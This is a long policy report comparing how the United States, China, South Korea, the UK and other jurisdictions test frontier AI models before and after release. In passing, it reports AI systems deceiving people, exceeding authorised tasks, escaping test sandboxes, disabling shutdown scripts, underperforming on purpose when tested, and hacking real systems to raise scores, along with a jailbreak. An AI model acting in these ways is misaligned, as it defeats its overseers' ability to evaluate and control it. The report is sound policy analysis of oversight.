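Lack of time is often a more immediate problem for outside evaluators than lack of money. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to a five-business-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It narrowed the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

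There are no agreed rules on publication either. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, and those that follow AEF-1 disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. A developer's own system card may give little detail about how testers reached a result. An evaluator that objects to the developer's terms can withdraw, but the developer can then hire a less demanding evaluator or launch the model without one.

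### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken company rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

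OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them. Nobody has published the messages, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who tells an evaluator about an undisclosed test result may well break a confidentiality rule.

The dispute shows that the accord does not specify what employees may tell evaluators. Evaluators learn a great deal from staff, who know which tests went badly and which questions to ask. Without an agreement that specifies what they may say, cautious employees will tell evaluators very little. California's whistleblower protections might not help these employees, because a private evaluator is not a public authority.

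### One model held back by its developer, another by the government

OpenAI stopped one release without any legal order. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did not meet OpenAI's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

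This is good evidence that a company's own tests can lead it to withhold a valuable product, but weaker evidence for relying on such tests, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have launched the model anyway. A company with less money or a closer competitor might have launched it, and no federal rule would have required that company to disclose the results.

On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, without systematically evaluating the model. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak in the model and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

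Sexton argues that the government therefore already has a veto over models but uses it unpredictably. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, faced no such order. For that comparison, the memo cites only a software company's article about the two models as coding tools, which does not prove unequal treatment. Even so, the government has published no criteria for the veto, so developers can't plan for it.

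### The FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want to replace some of these arrangements with a statute. In June 2026 they released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft, which invites comments and has no legal status. The draft's first part covers CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The draft would have the government license IVOs, the private verifiers that California has also adopted. Sexton reports that the original version gave CAISI at least $100 million a year.

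On 23 July the two introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed IVO to continually assess their governance, monitoring and risk reduction.

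| | CAISI's agreements today | The FRONTIER Act, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that sign | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones |
| Who checks | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | A federally licensed IVO, for the very largest developers |
| What they check | The model's abilities and safeguards | The developer's governance, monitoring and risk reduction |
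| What follows from an alarming result | The developer decides | The IVO reports an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model |

The Secretary's emergency power would cover models still in development, which the European Commission's powers generally do not. But an IVO would have to report only an *imminent* catastrophic risk, and a model that made biological weapons somewhat easier to build might not pose one. Sexton notes that neither the bill nor the draft requires anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released. *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) is therefore a slightly misleading title for an entry on the bill, whose main outside check covers how a company manages risk.

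OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he had told one of the bill's sponsors that the company backed the IVO provision. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised the IVO model, helped draft the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that government oversight would keep evaluators from "rubber-stamping stuff" to please large developers. Licensing would help keep out incompetent verifiers, but developers would still pay the IVOs that assess them.

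The bill went to two House committees, and Digital Policy Alert records no step after its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Could federal law override the states?

The Great American AI Act would temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The block could suspend the duties in California, New York and Illinois before a federal system was ready to replace them, depending on which laws the final text named. The FRONTIER Act would give states at least one role by letting their attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports.

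Without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an order in December 2025 meant to protect companies from the cost of varying state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A victory could encourage challenges to state laws on testing frontier models, though the Colorado law does not concern such tests. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three states' laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

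For the very largest developers, the FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments might be close enough to the Illinois audit for the state to accept the federal law in place of its own. The September accord would not qualify because it is not a law.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Sexton argues that the United States should require vetting of the most powerful AI models before release, as it does for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Under a voluntary system, a developer can withdraw at any time, perhaps just when its model is most dangerous. Sexton wants an independent evaluation to determine whether a model is safe to release, and wants the law to block any model that fails.

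The memo acknowledges that a government agency might take years over a decision that developers expect within weeks, and that a president could use the power to punish a disfavoured company. IVOs would be less exposed to such interference, but they would find it harder to get access to classified information.

Supporters of voluntary testing worry most about delay. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that reviews before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, could accept reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks", but fears a bloated bureaucracy that would cause America to lose its lead. Carvao supports early testing of a narrow class of models, but only under a statute with deadlines, clear standards and a right of appeal, because a safety review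 could otherwise gradually become a licensing system.

A more basic objection is that the tests are still too immature to justify a ban. A developer would challenge such a ban in court, and the government would have to defend a threshold that few scientists agree on. The tests can still be informative, even if their results are uncertain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for long-term goals.

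The best argument for the voluntary system is that it has sometimes worked. CAISI has run more than 40 tests, often on models without their usual safeguards, and companies have fixed flaws that it found. But the system depends on developers' goodwill, and they may allow little time for testing, as SecureBio's four days show. The comparison with China is also weaker than its supporters suggest, because a 20-day test run alongside a developer's own final checks need not delay a launch by 20 days.

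Congress could pass a short law requiring the largest developers to give CAISI or a licensed IVO a nearly finished model for at least 20 business days, and requiring the tester to publish a summary of the results. The developer would still decide whether to launch, knowing that the public would see the results. The law would need funding, because a centre with $10 million a year could not test every major release for a month.

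## China: security assessment before a public launch

Unlike the United States, China requires a check before launch. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must assess its safety, let officials test it and obtain a filing number. The national standard for the assessment sets numerical pass marks, whereas developers set their own risk tiers under the EU Code. The tests mostly cover the content a service produces and provide much less evidence about what the model could help someone do.

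### Which services need a filing

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means it could influence what large numbers of people think or do.

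In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous researcher, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that the authorities interpret the category broadly and may include some products meant only for businesses. The Measures have no threshold for compute or revenue, so DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, would need a filing to serve the Chinese public, as would a start-up's much smaller model.

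Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could therefore run a very capable model in its own research for a year before Article 17 applied. Article 17 also wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, though other laws might. The Measures don't mention publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. A company that does only that could argue that it provides no service, and that whoever builds a chatbot on the weights should file instead.

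Article 17 does not state that the filing must come before launch. It refers to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which let providers file up to ten working days after a service starts. The authorities kept that older filing, which is largely a formality, and added a much stricter one for generative AI. A lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

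### A filing from start to finish

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the stricter process. A company with a new chatbot would go through these steps:

1. It notifies the provincial cyberspace office and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses the service internally and writes a security assessment report. It also prepares its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
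3. It creates test accounts for officials, some with its additional content filters and some without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the office is dissatisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits them again.
5. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. A company that passes gets a filing number. One that fails must file again.
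6. The CAC publishes the filing, and the company can display the number in its product.

The guide gives no deadline for either review, which makes a launch date hard to plan. The accounts without filters are a good feature, because officials can see whether the model itself gives acceptable answers or depends on a filter to catch bad ones.

The guide describes an internal assessment. The national standard is also meant as a reference for third-party evaluation institutions, so a provider could hire one, but neither document requires this. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced its own tests to unnamed third parties. The authorities had not published what they test, but the lawyers all expected content to be the top priority. Some companies had to fine-tune their models several times before officials were satisfied.

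A company that only calls a filed model through an API can register with the local cyberspace office instead of submitting a security assessment report. This applies, for example, to a travel agency that adds such a model to its booking app.

After launch, a provider must update its filing when the details change. It must also repeat its in-house safety assessment after an "important" update, a term the standard does not define.

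Scholars disagree about whether these requirements amount to a licence. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers' observations that many firms only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, since a company gets its number only after two reviews.

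### The 31 risks in the national standard

The tests began with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included state research institutes and several companies whose services must meet it, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

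Accounts differ on whether providers must follow the standard. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it "recommended", while *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, lists it among the requirements providers must satisfy. The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended. But officials use the standard for filing and testing, so a provider that ignored it would have to persuade them in some other way that its service was safe.

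The standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025, English translation) lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, spreading false and harmful information | 50 |
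| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information, answers that cannot help the user | 20 |

The provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can decide which risks the other 870 cover.

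It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Using both is sensible, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first bank but fail the second. The second bank also means that a Chinese chatbot can't avoid politics altogether, and its answers must still comply with the content rules.

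### Sampling and pass marks

The assessment covers the training data as well as the model's answers.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
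| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refusals |

A data source can be a website, a supplier or an open dataset. If a provider samples 1,000 pages from a web forum and 60 contain banned material, it must leave the whole forum out.

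The 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are in the main text of the standard. The other marks and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix of reference methods, so a provider may have more freedom to depart from them.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. It allows up to 10% of answers to fail, but the test questions target the listed risks, so people asking ordinary questions should see far fewer bad answers.

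### What 900 acceptable answers show

If the assessor samples 1,000 answers, at least 900 must be acceptable. The 95% margin of sampling error at that score is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. A model with exactly 900 acceptable answers could have a true rate anywhere from about 88% to 92% on questions of this kind. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% would fail about 12% of the time. The test can therefore distinguish a good model from a poor one, but it cannot rank models close to the pass mark.

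The average can also hide a serious weakness, because the standard does not set a separate pass mark for each risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 50 would contribute about 25 questions to a sample of 1,000. A model could give unacceptable answers to every question on four such risks, about 100 failures, and still reach 90%. An official testing the service might still notice the problem.

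Providers can also prepare for the test, since they write the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to "optimize" the model and then testing it again. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of new questions, but training on the bank raises its score on the bank's questions to 97%. It would pass, but users would still get bad answers to some questions outside the bank. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem, and the authorities' unpublished tests reduce it further if they use new questions.

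Passing therefore shows that a model usually avoids banned or harmful content when asked questions from a known set. It shows little about dangerous capabilities, because no pass mark measures whether a model can break into a company network or help a novice make a pathogen, and the assessor does not have to give the model tools or try hard to bring out its full ability. The standard does require some technical checks, including regular searches for backdoors in the model.

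### Severe risks are mostly in guidance

Official documents now describe severe risks in detail. On 14 September 2026, TC260, the committee behind the standard, released its third AI safety framework in three years, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of models that deceive evaluators and hide their true abilities. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse after detecting a test, or broke into real systems to improve their test scores. It also describes agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative, and calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks.

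The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the previous version as a roadmap for future standards. This version is probably best read the same way, as a guide to what officials may later test.

The binding texts are vaguer. According to *Boiling the Frog*, Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The safety research group Concordia AI pointed out in *AI Safety in China #23* that the clause creates no new legal requirements. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Developers must improve their ability to detect, block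 and recover from improper behaviour, but a duty to improve is hard to enforce without a measure of success.

According to a Reuters report in The Standard, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Scholars have also drafted AI laws, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, but these are only proposals.

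China has state-backed tests for severe risks outside the filing process. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Providers can meet GB/T 45654-2025 without passing this benchmark.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an official white paper on arms control that warns about AI and dual-use chemicals but does not address other AI risks involving weapons of mass destruction. The same issue covers a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term. That ranking may already be out of date. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. On 1 September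 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about such escapes.

### Over a thousand filings and no published refusals

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 applications through the lighter procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures count services and applications, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services.

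The authorities approved 133 new filings in September and October but recorded only one change to an existing filing. Companies update their models often, so either few updates change the details on file or many go unreported.

Officials publish successful filings but not failed ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again, though some may keep trying for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed a filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

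The penalties in the Measures depend largely on other laws. Where those laws are silent, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

Documented cases of enforcement are scarce. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the law-firm analysts 解 and 赵 (2023), describes how a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023. The store told developers that they lacked the necessary permits. However, the store was a private company applying earlier rules on synthetic media two weeks before the Measures took effect, so the case reveals little about how officials punish a missing filing. Withholding a filing number is probably a stronger sanction than such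 punishment, because every extra round of testing delays the launch.

### A clear gate or a system of censorship?

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* makes the case for assessment before launch. Officials see a service before the public does, and they already have procedures for assessing services, monitoring them and responding to problems, which they could extend to more severe threats. A provider also knows the main pass marks in advance, whereas a signatory of the EU Code has to work out what "state of the art" requires. Carvao sees similar reasoning behind American testing, since both governments want to examine powerful models early in case enforcement after release comes too late.

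Critics object to the assessment's purpose. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that standards issued in the name of AI safety write the Communist Party's control of information into technical rules. The first group of risks in GB/T 45654-2025 supports this argument, because it lists harming the "national image" alongside promoting terrorism. A chatbot that accurately described a government failure could lose marks for it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still focus mainly on content and information security, and that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own.

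The critics describe more accurately what the tests measure today. The procedure is still impressive, and other governments could copy its early access, unfiltered test accounts and paired refusal tests without the political content. Its numerical marks are less of an advantage than they seem, because a precise score on a test that measures the wrong things can reassure people about a dangerous model.

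The security assessment would need more than additional test questions to cover severe risks. Testing whether an agent can attack a network requires specialists, tools and many long runs, and the authorities could not do that for two new services a day. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was considering a system in which only higher-risk models would face the thorough procedure. If the CAC adopted such a system and selected models by their capabilities rather than their influence on public opinion, it could spend weeks testing each of the most powerful models and use question banks for the rest.

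## South Korea, the United Kingdom and other countries

China's regulators can withhold a filing number until a chatbot passes their tests. Most other governments have much less influence over the leading models, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions in this position and found many rules about testing, but hardly any that bind model developers.

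### 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them binding

The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. None hosts a company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France qualifies because the estimated training compute of Mistral AI's models is below the threshold. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators for provisions on four subjects, including evaluation and verification. They accepted only primary texts. If a complete search found no rule on a subject, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

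A provision counted only if it directed someone to measure or check something and specified what that was. For example, the researchers would exclude a duty to audit every year if the text did not specify what the auditor should examine.

One paper counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen jurisdictions, and none in Peru, South Africa, Switzerland or Taiwan. Only six of the 136 (under 5%) are in binding law, compared with 22% of provisions across all four subjects in the paper.

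Self-assessment appears in 90 of the provisions and assessment by an independent third party in 30. Some provisions count in both groups because they offer a choice. The idea of using a third party usually comes from an older field of regulation. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial institutions, in its guidance, to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Banks already make similar checks on their other suppliers.

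Few of the texts define a failed test. Safety testing is the most common requirement, with 21 provisions, but most of these set no threshold, benchmark or failing result. A company could comply with such a provision by running almost any safety test and recording the score. Only the EU Code and the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own methods include human uplift tests. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, three of them in one document from the Australian state of New South Wales.

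These counts measure how much governments have written rather than how strong the rules are, because a long guidance document with many sections produces many records. Schwab and colleagues studied texts, not practice, and excluded defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments. A country could therefore test models thoroughly in secret and still look inactive in the data.

### Does South Korea require evaluation?

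South Korea's main AI law, which many English sources call the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 along with a decree that fills in the details. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) translates part of the law.

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about this law. Their abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Their chapter on evaluation, however, counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as one of two binding provisions that reach the company that built the model. (The other is Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act.)

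The abstract is right that South Korea encourages certification but does not require it. The official English heading of Article 30 is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The article lets the Minister of Science and ICT support businesses and other organisations that verify or certify AI voluntarily, according to the legal publisher Chambers. None of the five researchers had a strong command of Korean, so they relied on AI-assisted translation and expert checks. This may explain the paper's mistake.

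The binding duty is in Article 32, headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety". A company whose AI system exceeds the compute threshold must do three things:

1. Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle.
2. Set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents.
3. Submit the results to the minister.

Article 32 of South Korea's law places a binding duty on developers to assess risk, but a duty to evaluate their models only by implication. A developer could hardly credibly assess how well its new model hacks without giving it hacking exercises, yet Chambers' summary of the article mentions no required test, outside evaluator or pass mark. On this reading, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is the only one of the 136 provisions that clearly binds a developer to evaluate its model.

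Documents that rank below the decree may add more detail. The law firm Baker Botts described a draft package in which official notices would specify what companies must document and when they must file it. Non-binding guidelines would add checklists, examples and forms.

The Act does not name the most severe dangers. Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean rules refer to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but not to biological weapons or loss of control. A developer could argue that a report covering only the first four subjects is complete.

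### Which models the Korean rules cover

According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), Article 24 of the decree applies the duty to AI that was trained using at least 10^26 operations, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. A developer can calculate the number of operations, but the other two conditions are open to dispute. For example, a company that trained a very large model for weather forecasting might argue that the model has little effect on anyone's rights.

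In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That may no longer be true. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right and frontier training compute has kept doubling about every six months, a flagship model would have passed 10^26 FLOP roughly four months after GPT-5. The government would still have to decide whether that model met the other two conditions.

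The EU set safety duties for frontier models before South Korea did, and its compute threshold is a tenth as high as the Korean one. The Korea Herald was therefore misleading when it described South Korea as the first country to set such requirements, and when it contrasted South Korea's technical threshold with an EU approach based on how people use AI.

The Korean duty can apply to foreign developers. A company with no address in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets a size threshold, such as annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $681 million) or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met the criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The representative's tasks include helping to submit the results that Article 32 requires, so the ministry has someone in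 the country to pursue if the results do not arrive.

### When Korean fines begin

The minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The Korea Herald reports that the government can fine a company only if it ignores the order, and that the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 32 seconds. The order is a more serious threat because Article 32 requires companies to reduce risks as well as assess them, so the minister could try to use an order to demand better safeguards.

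The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, so ordinary enforcement will begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The government may extend the period and, until it ends, will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a violation of human rights. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, stresses that the government has suspended the sanctions but not the duties. A developer that first crosses the threshold this month must therefore comply with Article 32, even though it is unlikely to be fined for failing to do so.

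Korean legislators are already trying to change the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from a group of ten lawmakers, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. All nine were still at an early stage at the start of August, and seven were before the responsible committee.

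The designation bill would fill a gap, since a compute threshold can miss dangerous distilled models. It would also give officials broad discretion unless the final text specified what evidence they needed to designate a model.

### The United Kingdom tests by consent

The UK AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than almost any other public body. Its evaluators measure what a model can do, attack it to find weaknesses, test its safeguards and study how much it improves people's performance. It has counterparts in Japan, Canada, Singapore and several other countries, and resembles CAISI in the United States.

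The UK AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate, so it cannot require companies to hand over a model, set a minimum testing period or insist on a version without safeguards. It can publish its findings but cannot order a developer to change a model or delay a launch.

Suppose the institute discovers, three days before a launch, that a model gives novices real help with growing a dangerous virus. It can warn the developer and the government, but it has no power to stop the launch. Ministers could apply political pressure or look for another law that applies, though they would have very little time for either.

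Nearly all such bodies share this weakness. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Governments are also setting up these bodies faster than they are creating duties for developers. Of the 136 provisions, 30 assign evaluation to a national authority, and 23 set up institutes, test kits, standards programmes and similar resources without requiring anyone to run a test.

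In July 2026, models the institute was evaluating took unauthorized action against real systems and people, which showed the institute that testing needs its own safeguards.

### A British compact before a British bill

A British AI law could give the institute a right of access, but none is imminent. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

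Burnham set out the international plan on 30 November in a statement that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The United Kingdom will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

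So far, the compact is only a proposal. Even if the G20 agrees to it, a statement of principles would not by itself give the institute access to any model, and each government would still have to pass its own rules. If a bill has to wait for the compact, the institute will probably depend on developers' consent to test their models until at least the end of 2027, and developers may release several more generations of models by then.

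### Buying power, test kits and a voluntary code

Japan relies partly on the government's power as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying and using generative AI includes check sheets with testing requirements that suppliers must meet. A company selling a drafting assistant to a ministry, for example, would go through verification before release and again after a major model update. The second check is a good rule because an update can change a model's behaviour. But the guideline binds only companies that sell to the government.

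Japanese guidance may have more influence than its legal status suggests. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", citing the screening of telecommunications suppliers. A foreign developer with few contracts in Japan has less reason to take it that way.

New South Wales asks for more than Japan does. State agencies that want to use an AI system must check whether they can shut it down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. These are good questions, but an agency is poorly placed to answer them about a model built in California and will mostly have to rely on what the developer tells it.

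Singapore publishes testing methods that anyone may use. AI Verify, its government-backed testing framework, lists specific technical attacks, which few other official toolkits do. A 2026 "starter kit" covers testing applications built on language models. Singapore's guidance also covers red-teaming and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. A small company without a safety team can get a usable test plan from these materials for free. None of them are compulsory, and the only firm commitment Schwab and colleagues found is the government's promise to test frontier models itself. Singapore has also proposed a basic set of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers.

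Canada has a voluntary code of conduct and a safety institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. A national strategy published in 2026 commits the government to expanding the institute, and the national research council recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert also did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies bring AI to market.

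### Four bills that have not passed

Brazil, Chile, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would put binding duties on developers. None of the bills had passed by 30 July 2026.

| Country | Bill dates from | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2023 | Require providers to assess risks |
| Chile | 2024 | Require providers and deployers to evaluate their AI, in four separate provisions |
| Nigeria | 2025 | Require providers to assess risks, have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and make a minister report on compliance every year |
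| Kenya | 2026 | Require providers to assess risks, and have a regulator accredit AI auditors |

Chile's bill looks unlikely to pass as it stands. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. One added that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings. That text closely follows the EU AI Act.

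The Kenyan and Nigerian plans to accredit auditors are more ambitious than the audit law in Illinois, where no public body approves the auditor. They may also be harder to carry out, because a Kenyan regulator would have to judge auditors' competence with few accepted standards before those auditors could examine companies on another continent.

### What governments gain and lose by asking

Voluntary testing can take place before a model's release, when the developer can still fix what the testers find, whereas the European Commission generally cannot compel a test that early. Voluntary testers also need only the developer's agreement. The UK institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos while the Commission was still asking for access.

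Developers may also be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. If OpenAI and Anthropic had expected a fine, they might have had their lawyers review what they told British testers about the weaknesses of their safeguards.

In return, the developer decides which models the testers see and for how long. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also refuse to take part. If ten of twelve developers agreed to testing in a given year, the institute could truthfully report that it had examined ten models and helped to fix them, but the other two models might be the most dangerous, and their developers might have refused for that reason.

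A public institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may soften its reports to protect its access to the next model, as California's private evaluators may, but unlike them it does not need the developer's money.

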